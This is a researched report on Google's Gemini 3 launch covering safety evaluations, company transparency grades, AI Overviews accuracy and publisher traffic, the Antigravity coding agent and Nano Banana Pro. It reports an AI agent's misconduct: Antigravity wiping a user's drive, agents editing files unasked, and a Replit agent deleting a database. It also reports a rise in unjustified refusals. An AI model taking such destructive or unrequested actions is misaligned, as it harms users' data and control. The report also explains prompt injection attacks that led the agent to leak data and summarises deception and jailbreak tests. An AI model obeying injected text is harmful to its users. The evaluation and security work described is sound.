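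Gemini 3 Pro improved on text safety and tone but got worse on the other three tests. Mowshowitz agreed with Google that text safety was the most important test, but he was disappointed by the rise in unjustified refusals, a long-standing complaint about Gemini. Google says the model keeps such refusals "low".

Both can be right, because Google gives only the change in the rate. A rise of 3.7 points could take it from 1% to 4.7%, which most people would still call low, or from 20% to 23.7%. The "non-egregious" label is also less reassuring for an unjustified refusal than for a mildly offensive answer, because the refusal leaves the user without help.

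The two largest safety changes may be connected, because a more cautious model will produce less harmful text and also refuse more harmless requests. Mowshowitz thought risk aversion was the most likely cause. Google doesn't give a cause, and without the underlying rates it is hard to say whether the reduction in harmful text was worth the additional refusals.

### Independent safety tests

The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, tested Gemini 3 Pro for its AI Dashboard, which ranks models on both ability and risk. The risk score is the average of six tests, on a scale from 0 to 100 where lower is safer:

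- The Virology Capabilities Test's refusal set measures how useful a model is for biology questions that could serve research or weapons.
- Agent Red Teaming measures how well a model resists jailbreaks.
- A version of Humanity's Last Exam compares a model's stated confidence with its accuracy.
- MASK measures how easily pressure gets a model to give answers it should know are false.
- Machiavelli looks for strategic deception in text-based scenarios.
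- TextQuests Harm looks for intentionally harmful actions in text adventure games.

Gemini 3 Pro ranked first in both text and image ability but ninth in safety. Claude Opus 4.5 ranked safest, with a score of 33.6. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, said that Gemini was worse than GPT, Claude and Grok on jailbreaks, bioweapons assistance, overconfidence, deception and harm by agents. These results are consistent with Google's description of Gemini 3 as its most secure model yet, because Google compared it only with earlier Gemini models.

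The ranking is useful because the center ran the same tests on every model, but it averages such different things that the result is hard to interpret. Overconfidence, such as being right 40% of the time while claiming to be 90% sure, counts as much towards the score as helping with dangerous biology. Gemini 3 Pro's tendency to guess would have hurt its result on the confidence test. Two of the other tests use fictional settings, where a model may act harmfully partly because it is following the story. Ninth place is therefore better evidence that Gemini 3 Pro was unreliable in several ways than of how likely it was to cause a disaster compared with other models.

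*Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models tried to persuade a user of a harmful claim, such as one in favour of terrorism or violence, when instructed to do so. Leading models refuse virtually every direct request for help with a crime, but many will argue for the same crime if told to persuade someone else.

| Model | Attempts to persuade on clearly harmful topics |
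|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro, low reasoning | About 90% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, high reasoning | About 25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 35% |
| GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 | Near zero |

Kowal and colleagues concluded that Gemini had become worse. That is true at the low reasoning setting, but at the high setting Gemini 3 Pro made attempts less often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, for which they report a rate of 35%. Gemini 3 Pro did worse at both settings than OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which stayed near zero at every level of reasoning and showed that the problem was fixable.

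The prompt's wording affected the results less than the reasoning setting did. The original prompt called the exercise a research study and told the model to persuade "as if your life depends on it". When Kowal and colleagues removed both phrases, Gemini 3 Pro still tried to persuade 75% of the time. Results for earlier versions of Gemini Pro had risen and fallen with no clear trend, and Gemini 3 Flash refused more often than Gemini 3 Pro. This suggests that Google was not testing for the problem consistently.

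The outside testers in Google's report found few overtly harmful answers on extremism and harm to democracy. That finding could be correct if most of their prompts were direct requests. Readers can't check whether they were, because the published description, "approximately 75k prompts", doesn't show which kinds of request the testers tried.

The test doesn't show whether the arguments would work, and it would be unethical to try them on real people. But Kowal and colleagues question Google's statement that Gemini 3 Pro was no more persuasive than Gemini 2.5 Pro. The odds of people switching sides, one of the measures, were more than twice as high with the new model, though the estimate was so uncertain that even this difference was not statistically significant. They think the most likely explanation is that the new model was more persuasive and Google had too few participants to prove it.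 That is a fair reading of the averages, but the uncertainty makes it only a best guess.

### Grades for the company

Two indices published in December 2025 graded companies on safety or openness. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, from Stanford University and other institutions, scores 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators of what they disclose. The average score was 40 points, which Stanford University (2025) describes as a marked decline from the previous year. The index assessed Google on Gemini 2.5, so it reflects Google's disclosure practices before Gemini 3.

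Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report* gave Google credit for five of the first 20 indicators, which concern training data. Google earned points for explaining how websites can opt out of its data collection, how it tells users that it may train on their data, and what it uses AI-generated data for. It earned none on the indicators covering its largest data sources, what it paid for licensed data, or how it treated the workers who produced data.

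Google argued that detailed disclosure would help attackers plant harmful material in its training data. This is a reasonable argument against listing exact sources, but a much less persuasive one against disclosing the total amount of data or the mix of languages. Google said only that it does not disclose these.

The scoring is strict. Google lost the first point, for listing the ways it acquires data, partly because it wrote "for example", which left unclear whether the list was complete. The Gemini 3 Pro model card has a fuller list that closely follows the index's categories, including public datasets, web crawling, licensed data, user data and AI-generated data. That list would have a good chance of earning the point, so Google's disclosure improved a little with the new model. One possible conflict of interest is that Kevin Klyman, a lead author of the index, took a job at Google in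 October 2025. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) says the scores were final before then.

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against catastrophic risks from AI, instead asked experts to grade companies' safety practices. The panel used public material and a survey that five of the eight companies answered, according to Fortune (2025). The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) gives these grades to the top three companies:

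| Area | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | B | B | C+ |
| Current harms | C+ | C− | C |
| Safety frameworks | C+ | C+ | C+ |
| Existential safety | D | D | D |
| Governance and accountability | B− | C+ | C− |
| Information sharing | A− | B | C |
| Overall | C+ | C+ | C |

Google DeepMind matched its two rivals on its safety framework but was furthest behind them on information sharing and governance. Mowshowitz had reached a similar conclusion from one model's documents. Google DeepMind's overall score was 2.08, up from 1.76 in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2025* (2025).

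The grades depend on the panel's view of good practice. In July 2026, the panel gave Google DeepMind another C. Several of the seven reviewers are prominent advocates with serious concerns about advanced AI, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Their concerns might make all the grades harsh, but would not obviously put Google behind Anthropic and OpenAI.

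### Reporting in 2026

In February 2026, Google released its upgraded Deep Think without any safety results. According to Mowshowitz, Google said that the new version did not trigger the framework's requirements, but that it had run extra tests and would publish the results soon. This is hard to reconcile with Google's statement in its November framework report that it would reassess later versions that had "a material increase in performance". Deep Think's score on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles had risen from 45% to 85%.

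Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, thought the critics had overlooked the main issue. He argued that anyone willing to pay for enough computation could get similar results from an existing model, so companies should test each model at high spending levels from the start. This is a good argument about a mode that only adds computation, but the new Deep Think turned out to run on a new model, Gemini 3.1 Pro.

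Google published results for both a little later, in the Gemini 3.1 Pro model card. Google summarized each area briefly and referred readers to the Gemini 3 Pro report for details, though that report describes tests of the older model. On cyberattacks, for example, Google said the new model was more capable than Gemini 3 Pro but still below the critical level, and did not say how many challenges it had solved. Mowshowitz called the summary far better than nothing but still "rather unacceptable" for a model that might be the most capable available.

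On 17 April 2026, Google DeepMind published version 3.1 of the Frontier Safety Framework. The main addition is a set of Tracked Capability Levels for harm that is significant but not severe. There are two so far, one for weapons and one for stealth and situational awareness. The stealth level has almost the same definition as a critical level in the previous version, which had no release rule for that level. A model that reaches the stealth level now needs a review of its remaining risk before Google releases it or uses it for high-risk internal work.

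Google also strengthened its recommended protection against the theft of models that could be misused, with more attention to threats from its own staff. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis by a researcher at the think tank GovAI, welcomes both changes. It also points out that Google does not explain how "significant" harm differs from "severe" harm, who can block a release, or when it will consult outside experts.

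The new version gives Google more room in deciding when to retest. In November, Google described one condition for reassessing an updated model, a meaningful gain in ability. Version 3.1 also requires Google to believe that the gain could undermine its reasons for considering the model's risk acceptable. That wording could make a release like February's Deep Think easier to defend. Google still sets no deadline for publishing its results, although the British lawmakers had asked for one.

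The law now fills part of that gap. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, and to publish a transparency report by the time they release each new frontier model. The report must summarise the developer's assessment of catastrophic risks and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. Google could therefore no longer legally release a new frontier model in California and wait three weeks to publish its first safety document, as it did with Gemini 2.5 Pro. But because the law requires summaries, it does not clearly require more detail than Google gave for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI give regulators a fuller report on each of their most capable models, but they don't have to publish all of it.

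## Launch in Google Search and the Gemini app

Google put Gemini 3 Pro into Search on the day it announced the model, which it had not done with any earlier Gemini. That day, only US subscribers to two paid plans, Google AI Pro and AI Ultra, could use it in Search (Reid, 2025, *Google Search with Gemini 3*). In the Gemini app, free users could choose it too (Snyder, *Google's Gemini Agent can orchestrate complex tasks on your behalf*).

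| Product | Who could use Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025 | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini app | Everyone, as the worldwide rollout reached them | Select "Thinking" from a menu; higher limits for subscribers |
| AI Mode in Search | AI Pro and Ultra subscribers in the United States | Select "Thinking" from a menu |
| AI Overviews in Search | Nobody yet | Promised within weeks for US subscribers' hardest questions |
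| Gemini Agent, in the app | AI Ultra subscribers in the United States | Web version only |

Pichai's figures of 2 billion monthly users for AI Overviews and 650 million for the Gemini app don't measure first-day use of Gemini 3. Both figures predate the model's release, AI Overviews did not yet run on it, and app users got it only if they selected it from the menu.

The same-day release shows good engineering, because Google evidently connected the model to live search results and made it reliable enough for ordinary customers before the announcement. The release also suggests some confidence, since a bad answer in Search embarrasses Google more than one in a developer's test. However, Google limited the risk by starting with a small group of users who had to select the model. The release date doesn't show whether the answers improved, which would require testing the products.

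### How AI Mode answers a question

AI Mode uses a technique that Google calls "query fan-out", which turns one question into several searches. If someone asks which of two cities would suit a family with an asthmatic child and no car, the system might search separately for air quality, children's clinics, bus routes and rents in each city. The model then combines the results into one answer with links to the sources.

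Reid wrote that Gemini 3 improved this process because it could run more searches and interpret the question better, so it could find pages that the older system missed. Reid gave no measurements of either improvement.

Google also planned to choose the model automatically, sending the hardest questions to Gemini 3 and simpler ones to faster models. This saves computation, but two people using AI Mode may get answers from different models. Users therefore can't predict the quality of their answers in Search from Gemini 3 Pro's benchmark scores.

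AI Overviews also draw on web pages. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) describes a custom Gemini model that works with Google's ranking system and database of facts. Google decides when to show an overview. In the paper's sample of trending US searches, overviews appeared for 65% of searches phrased as questions but fewer than 10% of the others.

### Interfaces written for a single question

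Gemini 3 can also write a small program as part of its answer. Reid's examples for AI Mode include a simulation of three bodies pulling on one another by gravity and a calculator for comparing two mortgages.

For a loan of *P* dollars at a monthly interest rate *r*, repaid over *n* months, such a calculator would work out the monthly payment as

*P* × *r* / (1 − (1 + *r*)^(−*n*))

Suppose a buyer needs to borrow $300,000. A 30-year loan at 6% a year costs $1,799 a month and about $348,000 in total interest, while a 15-year loan at 5.5% costs $2,451 a month and about $141,000 in interest. An ordinary written answer could give the same figures, but the calculator lets the buyer change the rate or the amount and see the result immediately. However, a mistake in the formula would make every result wrong, and most users would never look at the code.

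Google added two experimental versions of this idea to the Gemini app. "Visual layout" arranges an answer like a magazine page, with photos and parts the user can adjust. "Dynamic view" writes a custom interactive page, such as a Van Gogh gallery with the story behind each painting. According to Google's *Gemini 3 brings upgraded smarts and new capabilities to the Gemini app*, some users would at first see only one, so that the company could compare the two.

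*Generative UI* (Leviathan, Valevski and colleagues, 2026) explains how Google builds these pages. The model can use web search and image generation, and it receives detailed instructions. An early version, about 3,000 words long, required the model to plan an application, look up the facts and leave out any button that would not work. The model then writes a complete web page, and small programs fix common errors in it.

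Leviathan and colleagues, who work at Google, also asked people to compare the generated pages with other formats. For about 90 prompts from LMArena, raters preferred the generated page to an ordinary formatted answer 83% of the time and the ordinary answer 14% of the time. When the alternative was a page by a freelance web developer, who typically spent three to five hours on it, raters preferred the developer's page in 50% of comparisons and the generated one in 35%.

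The raters saw finished pages and did not have to wait for generation, which often takes a minute or two. That wait may be fine for a lesson on fractals but is far too long for someone checking a shop's opening hours. The raters also said which page they preferred, not whether its facts were right.

Google's claim that Gemini 3 "unlocks" these interfaces is a little strong, because Gemini 2.5 Pro could already generate them. When Leviathan and colleagues ran the same system on the older model, it produced no faulty pages either. Gemini 3 did improve the results. If their ratings use the standard Elo scale, raters would prefer the Gemini 3 version 58% of the time on the LMArena prompts and 72% on a second set of prompts, which mostly asked for information.

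### Gemini Agent

Gemini Agent, also new in the app, can browse the web and use the user's Gmail, calendar and other Google services. In Google's example, a user asks it to book a mid-size SUV for next week's trip at under $80 a day. The agent finds the flight details in the user's email, compares rental cars within the budget and prepares the booking.

Google designed the agent to ask for confirmation before important steps such as buying something or sending a message, and the user can take over at any time. These checks could stop an agent that misreads a flight date from buying the wrong ticket, but the user still has to pay attention.

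Google called the feature experimental and published no success rate for it. At launch, only US Ultra subscribers could use it, so it was more of a trial than a mass-market product.

### The wider rollout

Google then extended Gemini 3 Pro in AI Mode to nearly 120 countries and territories, in English, according to its *Gemini 3 and Nano Banana Pro in Search*. It remained limited to Pro and Ultra subscribers. In the Gemini app, Gemini 3 Flash became the default in December, so people who never opened the model menu began using a Gemini 3 model.

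AI Overviews had moved to Gemini 3 by February 2026, according to a New York Times article excerpted by The Living Library. Gemini 3 did not reach the audience of 2 billion that Pichai had cited until that change. Much of that audience may have been getting answers from a faster model than Gemini 3 Pro, because Google planned to save its best model for the hardest questions.

### Accuracy of AI Overviews

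Oumi, a start-up that sells tools for building AI models, tested AI Overviews for The New York Times before and after the change. It ran 4,326 searches from SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of hard factual questions, in October 2025 and again in February 2026. Oumi used GPT-5 to check whether each overview contained the right answer, and its own model to check whether the cited sources supported each claim. Staff checked a small sample by hand.

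The first two rows below come from The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*, and the third follows from them.

| Result | Gemini 2, October 2025 | Gemini 3, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Overviews with the right answer | 85% | 91% |
| Right answers that the cited sources did not fully support | 37% | 56% |
| Overviews both right and fully supported | About 54% | About 40% |

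The share of wrong answers fell from 15% to 9%, too large a drop to be chance with so many questions. But answers became harder to check, because the linked pages were less likely to support everything in them. Google may also have changed other parts of Search between October and February, so the new model may not account for all of either change.

Google said the study had "serious holes". A spokesperson said that SimpleQA does not resemble what people search for and that some of its official answers are wrong. Google prefers SimpleQA Verified, its own version of the test. Oumi replied that Gemini models' scores on the two versions are within about 3% of each other. This is a good answer to the complaint about errors, but it does not address whether the questions resemble real searches.

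Chandler (2026), in *Google AI Overviews*, used the 9% error rate to estimate more than 600 million inaccurate answers a day, assuming 5 trillion searches a year, half of which produce an overview. Google's point about realism weakens this estimate, the most alarming to come out of the study, because SimpleQA's questions are deliberately difficult and the error rate on everyday searches is probably lower.

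Oumi's standard for support was also strict. An overview failed if any claim in it lacked support, and Oumi checked claims only against the passages Google linked to, not the rest of the page. By this method, 67% of individual claims had support.

Xu and colleagues collected overviews for trending searches in March and April 2026, split them into 98,020 claims and checked these against the full text of the cited pages. The pages supported 89% of the claims, contradicted 2.7%, disagreed with one another about 1.4% and did not mention 7.0%. Part of the difference from Oumi's result may come from the more generous method, and part from easier subjects, since half of the searches were about sports.

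Results were much worse for health questions. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) put 3,611 of them to Google in September 2026 and estimated that the cited pages supported only 57% of the statements with a citation. One overview advised a parent to keep a child awake after a bump to the head, but none of its sources recommended this.

Agnoli and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 grade the overviews against doctors' lists of what a good answer should include and avoid. The overviews scored 38% overall, 54% on accuracy and 22% on completeness. Where the doctors had listed a specific inaccurate or potentially harmful claim to avoid, 22% of overviews made such a claim.

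The questions came from a test designed for chatbots and averaged 44 words, so a short search summary was likely to lose points for completeness, though that doesn't excuse the harmful claims. The study took place ten months after Gemini 3's launch and didn't include an earlier version for comparison, so it can't show whether Gemini 3 made health answers better or worse.

Agnoli and colleagues found no relationship between an overview's accuracy and how well its sources supported it, so better citations would not necessarily fix the errors. An overview can accurately repeat a page that is wrong, or give correct advice that isn't in its sources.

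### Clicks to publishers

Websites that earn money from visitors lose revenue when people read Google's summary instead of visiting them. The best evidence comes from a randomised experiment. *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026) recruited 1,065 people in the United States in January 2026 and tracked their browsing for up to two weeks. A browser extension hid AI Overviews from one group and left Google unchanged for another.

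On searches that triggered an overview, people who saw it clicked on ordinary results 0.38 times per search, compared with 0.61 times for people whose overview was hidden. That is 38% fewer clicks, a figure Agarwal and Sen later revised to 39.8%. Hiding the overviews did not change how often people searched or how satisfied they were with the results.

Ad clicks did not change either, so the experiment shows no sign of the threat to Google's ad income that Awadallah had predicted. Publishers fared worse. At least half of the pages that AI Overviews cite carry display ads, according to Xu and colleagues, so publishers often lose income when they lose a visit.

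Google has argued that the visits publishers still get from pages with AI Overviews are higher quality. In Agarwal and Sen's data, people who clicked through stayed about as long and left as quickly whether or not they had seen an overview, which counts against that claim.

A third group had to use AI Mode for every search and clicked on publishers' sites even less. Many people in that group dropped out or found ways around the extension, which makes the result only suggestive but does show that not everyone wanted a chatbot in place of a search engine.

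The experiment compared searches with and without overviews, rather than old overviews with new ones, so none of this measures the effect of Gemini 3 itself. Some publishers' losses also began well before Gemini 3 came out in November 2025. Business Insider's search traffic fell 55% between April 2022 and April 2025, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks*.

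Previously, publishers could keep their pages out of AI Overviews only by using settings that also affected their ordinary search listings. In June 2026, Britain's competition authority ordered Google to let them opt out without losing their ranking (Stan, 2026, *UK forces Google to offer AI search opt-out for publishers*). The order also covers AI Mode, requires clear links to sources and gives Google nine months to comply (CBINEWS, 2026, *英国监管机构命令谷歌为发布商提供AI概览退出选项*). Google began testing an opt-out with a limited number of British sites and said it would gradually extend it worldwide.

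The European Commission had opened its own antitrust investigation in 2025. *Brussels is asking publishers whether Google’s AI opt-out is any use* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission sent publishers a questionnaire about the new opt-out, with answers due by 28 August 2026.

Agarwal and Sen doubt that an opt-out would bring many readers back. If one newspaper withdraws, Google can still write an overview from other sites, and the newspaper loses its citation as well as the click. The citation brings few readers anyway, since links inside overviews produced only about 8% of all clicks in the experiment. Agarwal and Sen suggest making the source links much more prominent, because clicks fell mainly in searches where the overview was at the top of the page.

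## Antigravity and the evidence on agentic coding

On the day it launched Gemini 3, Google also released Antigravity, a desktop program in which AI agents write, run and test software. It was free for individuals during a public preview and ran on macOS, Windows and Linux, according to *Build with Google Antigravity* by Google (2025).

Programmers already had several popular AI coding tools. Cursor, from the start-up Anysphere, is a code editor with AI built in. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are agents that many programmers run from a command line. On launch day, Willison (2025) wrote that Antigravity seemed at first like another copy of Cursor, but that he found it more interesting after a closer look.

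### From a request to a finished program

Antigravity had three main parts at launch. The first was an ordinary code editor, a modified version of Microsoft's VS Code. The second, the Agent Manager, was a separate window where a user could start several agents on different projects and follow their progress. The third was an extension for the Chrome browser that let the agents open and test the web pages they were building.

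Most AI coding editors kept the agent in a sidebar next to the code. In launch week, Antigravity's engineering lead, Kevin Hou, gave a talk about where developers should supervise an agent that does more than edit code. According to a summary by the conference organiser AI Engineer, Google's answer was the Agent Manager, which lets developers look at the whole job rather than individual edits.

Pichai's announcement used a flight tracker as its example. Suppose a user asks for a web page that shows the status of any flight. The work would go roughly as follows:

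1. The agent writes a task list and a plan, which might cover where to get the flight data and which files to create. The user can comment on the plan as on a shared document, and the agent takes the comments into account while it keeps working.
2. The agent writes the code in the editor.
3. It starts the program from the terminal, the window for typed commands.
4. It opens the page in the browser, enters a flight number and checks that the right status appears. A separate Google model, Gemini 2.5 Computer Use, controls the browser. If the check fails, the agent goes back to the code.
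5. It writes a "walkthrough", a report on what it has done, and can add screenshots or a recording of the browser test.

Google calls the plans, reports, screenshots and recordings "artifacts". They are a compromise between showing everything the agent does, which is tedious to read, and handing over the code with no explanation. Google thought neither extreme would earn a user's trust, according to VentureBeat.

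Artifacts make an agent's work quicker to check, but they don't always reveal serious faults, so someone still has to read the code for anything important. A recording may show that the page works for one flight, but not what happens when a flight is cancelled or whether the code exposes the password for the data service. A screenshot is better evidence than the written summary, because the agent writes the summary of its own work.

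### The Windsurf deal

Much of the team behind Antigravity came to Google from Windsurf, a start-up with its own AI code editor. OpenAI had offered $3 billion for the company, but OpenAI's exclusive right to negotiate expired in July 2025, and Google announced its own deal the same day, as Fortune (2025) reported.

Google hired Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, and co-founder Douglas Chen, and licensed some of its technology, but did not buy the company. Bloomberg's *Google Is Said to Pay $2.4 Billion for Windsurf Assets, Talent* (2025) attributes the price to people familiar with the matter, since Google declined to comment on the terms. About 40 other employees moved to Google, according to Sacra's *Codeium split between Google and Cognition*. Cognition, another AI coding company, bought the rest of the business, including the editor, brand and customer relationships.

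Antigravity came out four months later. Gergely (2026), reviewing a later version in *The Pulse*, called the original "pretty much a clone of Windsurf". Johann Rehberger's *Antigravity Grounded! Security Vulnerabilities in Google's Latest IDE*, published on Embrace The Red, describes weaknesses in Antigravity that researchers had already reported in Windsurf. The shared flaws and the four-month schedule make it likely that Google reused much of Windsurf's code. The speed of the launch is therefore better evidence that Google could pay for a team and its technology than that its existing staff could build a coding tool quickly.

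Antigravity also supported Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS, which anyone can download, but not GPT-5.1, OpenAI's newest model. Google also made Gemini 3 Pro available in coding tools from other companies, including Cursor, GitHub and JetBrains. People could use either Antigravity or Gemini without the other, so the popularity of one is a poor measure of the other's.

### Early use and what it can show

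Willison tried Antigravity on launch day by asking it to add Gemini 3 support to a plugin. The agent drew up a plan and worked well at first, then stopped with a model provider overload error. Google had promised generous limits on free use of Gemini 3 Pro, but users soon reported hitting limits that reset every five hours, according to Smith.

Benchmarks like SWE-bench Verified, where Gemini 3 Pro was about level with its rivals, leave out interruptions that stop an agent before it finishes a program, however good the model is. They also don't measure how long a person spends checking the work, or whether the agent changes files it wasn't asked to touch. Testers usually run the tasks in disposable copies of a computer system, where a destructive command does no lasting harm. User reports can reveal all these problems.

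They are much weaker evidence about which model is better. A coding product combines a model with a harness, a set of permissions and a supply of computing power, and any of these can cause a failure. Willison's overload error, for example, had nothing to do with the model's skill. The harness alone can change a score by more than the gap between two rival models, as it did for GPT-5.3-Codex on Terminal-Bench 2.0.

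Other companies' early tests of Gemini 3 Pro were more systematic but still hard to interpret. Smith reports that GitHub found it 35% more accurate than Gemini 2.5 Pro at solving software engineering problems, and that JetBrains saw the number of benchmark tasks solved rise by more than 50%. GitHub's figure could mean a rise from 20% to 27% or from 60% to 81%. GitHub's result is plausible because Gemini's score on SWE-bench Verified rose by 28% in relative terms. But neither figure compares Gemini with Claude or GPT, and both companies were adding the model to their own products.

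Antigravity did allow a fairer comparison, since a user could give the same task to Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the same program. But with success rates around 70%, a ten-point difference between the models could be distinguished from chance only after about 160 tasks each. Google could also have tuned the program's instructions to favor Gemini.

### Leaked data and a wiped drive

Security researchers began to report problems within a day of the launch. Aaron Portnoy of the security company Mindgard found that a harmful project could leave behind code that kept running after the user closed the project, according to The Mainstream's *Google’s Antigravity AI coding platform faces security concerns after launch* (2025). Another company, PromptArmor, found that outside content could get the agent to run commands and leak data, according to TechRadar's *Google's AI-powered Antigravity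 IDE already has some worrying security issues*.

This kind of attack is called prompt injection. A language model receives the user's request and the contents of a web page as one stream of text, and it can mistake an instruction hidden in the page for one from the user. A chatbot may then only give a strange answer, but a coding agent can do more damage because it can read private files, run commands and contact other computers.

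Google said in its launch announcement that Gemini 3 was more resistant to prompt injection than its predecessors. Greater resistance can still leave a serious risk, because an attacker can place the same text where many agents will read it. If a model resists 99 out of 100 attacks, an attacker who reaches 1,000 agents should still succeed with about ten.

A week after the launch, Willison (2025) noted that Google's page for security researchers listed data leaks and unwanted code execution through the browser agent as "known issues" that the company was working to fix. Researchers could not claim a reward for reporting them again. Google was open about these weaknesses, but it had released the program to the public without fixing them and advertised it to hobbyists as well as professionals.

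A user can also lose data without any attacker. The Register's *Google Antigravity vibe-codes user's entire drive out of existence* (2025) describes a photographer in Greece, identified only as Tassos M, who knew a little web programming and wanted a program to sort photos into folders by rating. While working on it, the agent deleted the contents of an entire drive, bypassing the Recycle Bin. When asked, the agent replied that a command meant to clear the project's temporary files had run on the whole drive instead.

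The main evidence is Tassos's own account, with a video of the program's console. The agent's explanation is plausible, but a model can produce a convincing explanation of a mistake whether or not it is correct. Most of the files were backed up elsewhere. Google said it was investigating, and several other users reported that Antigravity had deleted parts of their projects.

Tassos accepted part of the blame for turning on Turbo mode, which lets the agent run commands without asking, but thought the rest belonged to Google for building a tool with no guardrails against obviously dangerous commands. That is a fair division, because a beginner can't be expected to recognise a command that will erase a drive, and the program could require confirmation before running it.

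A security guide on the site Agentpedia advises users to change five default settings immediately, including these three:

| Setting | Default | Safer choice |
|---|---|---|
| Running terminal commands | The agent judges which commands are safe to run without asking | Ask about every command that the user has not approved in advance |
| Files outside the project | The agent can read and change them | No access |
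| Websites the agent may open | A list that includes some risky sites | Only the sites the project needs |

The second setting could have protected the photographer's other files if the program also applied it to terminal commands. Willison recommended limiting the damage by giving coding agents passwords and keys only for test accounts with strict spending limits.

Stricter permissions have drawbacks, however. An agent that needs 40 commands to finish a job might stop 40 times for approval, and a user who has to watch for each request gains little from running several agents in the background. People also tend to approve requests without reading them when there are many. The default settings were risky partly because they let several agents work in the background without constant approval, which was the product's main attraction.

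In April 2026, researchers reported another critical flaw, which let attackers get past the program's security restrictions, and Google fixed it, according to the OECD's *Critical Remote Code Execution Vulnerability in Google's Antigravity AI IDE Patched* (2026). In July, a user wrote in *CRITICAL BUG*, a post on Google's developer forum, that the agent had erased the main drive of a Windows laptop. Such reports don't show how often Antigravity deletes files, or whether it does so more often than its competitors. The Register also describes how a tool from Replit deleted a customer's production database in the summer of 2025.

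### Antigravity in 2026

Google redesigned the product in May 2026. Antigravity 2.0 is a separate program for directing agents, which can work in parallel or on a schedule, according to Google's tutorial. It has no code editor. The old editor continued as Antigravity IDE, and Google recommended using the new program alongside any editor the developer liked, including those from other companies.

In a review, Gergely called the upgrade "rushed, sloppy, and poorly thought out". When Gergely updated the old editor, it became a second copy of Antigravity 2.0, leaving no editor. Developers complained that the agent edited files without asking and used up the daily allowance of a $100-a-month subscription within minutes. Antigravity 2.0 offered neither Claude Opus 4.7 nor GPT-5.5, the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI at the time. Google was also replacing Gemini CLI, its open-source command-line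 tool, with a closed-source one that did not work with some other companies' editors.

Gergely thought Google had rushed to meet its annual conference date, and predicted that most users would try other companies' tools and few would stay. This is one informed reviewer's opinion, and most of the complaints concern the product rather than the model. The exception is the complaint about unrequested edits, which developers blamed on Gemini 3.5 Flash.

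Google had already suspended some users in February for using its models through OpenClaw, a third-party agent, saying they were degrading the service. Some of them also had trouble with their wider Google accounts, according to the OECD's *Google Restricts and Suspends AI Ultra and Antigravity Users* (2026). In December, Google clarified that other agents may now call Antigravity through approved routes and that a penalty affects only access to Antigravity, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *谷歌Antigravity为所有用户重置Gemini额度，允许从其他智能体框架调用AGY* (2026).

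By late 2026, the program had many more features. *The complete guide to Google Antigravity* (Copes, 2026) describes a planning command, automated jobs and a sandbox that restricts what an agent can reach on the computer. According to *Google launches cloud developer plugin for Antigravity* (Sugue, 2026), a new add-on for Google's cloud service blocks any change that would cost money until the user approves it. The photographer had lacked this kind of check, although the add-on prevents unapproved charges and does not protect files on a hard drive.

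The free version of Antigravity no longer includes Google's best models. In November 2025, anyone could use Gemini 3 Pro in it. A year later, free users got Gemini 4 Hydrogen, while Gemini 4 Carbon and Neon required a paid plan, according to IT之家's *谷歌Antigravity周活跃用户突破500万，官方将为所有用户重置Gemini额度* (2026). Google also removed some older models at the start of December to free computing power for Neon.

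On 5 December 2026, Mohan, who now leads Antigravity, announced that it had 5 million weekly users. Google had said the day before that daily users were up by more than 60%, according to Faisal (2026) in *Google's Antigravity Hits 5 Million Weekly Users as Gemini Quota Resets*. Those figures are evidence against Gergely's prediction that few would stay, although they don't show how many users from May remain.

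Five million weekly users is a lot for a programming tool. When Gemini 3 came out, Pichai said that a total of 13 million developers had built something with Google's generative models. But the five million figure comes from Google and doesn't measure how much work people do with Antigravity or how many of them pay. Google had also built Antigravity into the Gemini app for macOS in October (Li, 2026, *Google Antigravity is now built into Gemini app for macOS*), which may have brought in people who were not looking for a coding tool. And it had refilled everyone's Gemini allowance 19 times since May, about once every 11 days, which encourages people to come back.

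Antigravity therefore gave Google a substantial place among coding tools, but its rank is unclear without comparable figures for Cursor, Claude Code and Codex. It did less to show whether Google's models were the best at coding. Artificial Analysis's coding scores, on which Google led in February 2026 but not in October, come from testing the models directly, so Antigravity's success or failure did not affect them.

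## Nano Banana Pro and the checking of AI-made images

Google released the image model Nano Banana Pro on 20 November 2025, two days after Gemini 3 Pro. The new image model can produce a convincing fake news broadcast within seconds. On the same day as the release, Google added a check to the Gemini app that looks for an invisible mark in images made by Google's AI.

### How the model makes an image

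Like Gemini 3 Pro, Nano Banana Pro reasons through a complex request before it answers. It makes up to two interim images to test the composition and logic, according to Google's *Image generation with Gemini (aka Nano Banana 🍌)*. For a poster on how to make cardamom tea, for example, the model can work out the steps and their order, then find a layout that fits them all. Developers can't turn this process off, but Google doesn't charge for the interim images.

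Google has disclosed little about how the model generates images. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Image Model Card* (2025) refers readers to the Gemini 3 Pro model card for the architecture, but Gemini 3 Pro produces only text.

The model can use Google Search for current facts, such as a weather forecast. At launch, it received no pictures from the search results, so it could chart the forecast but could not copy the look of a building missing from its training data. Google has since added image search.

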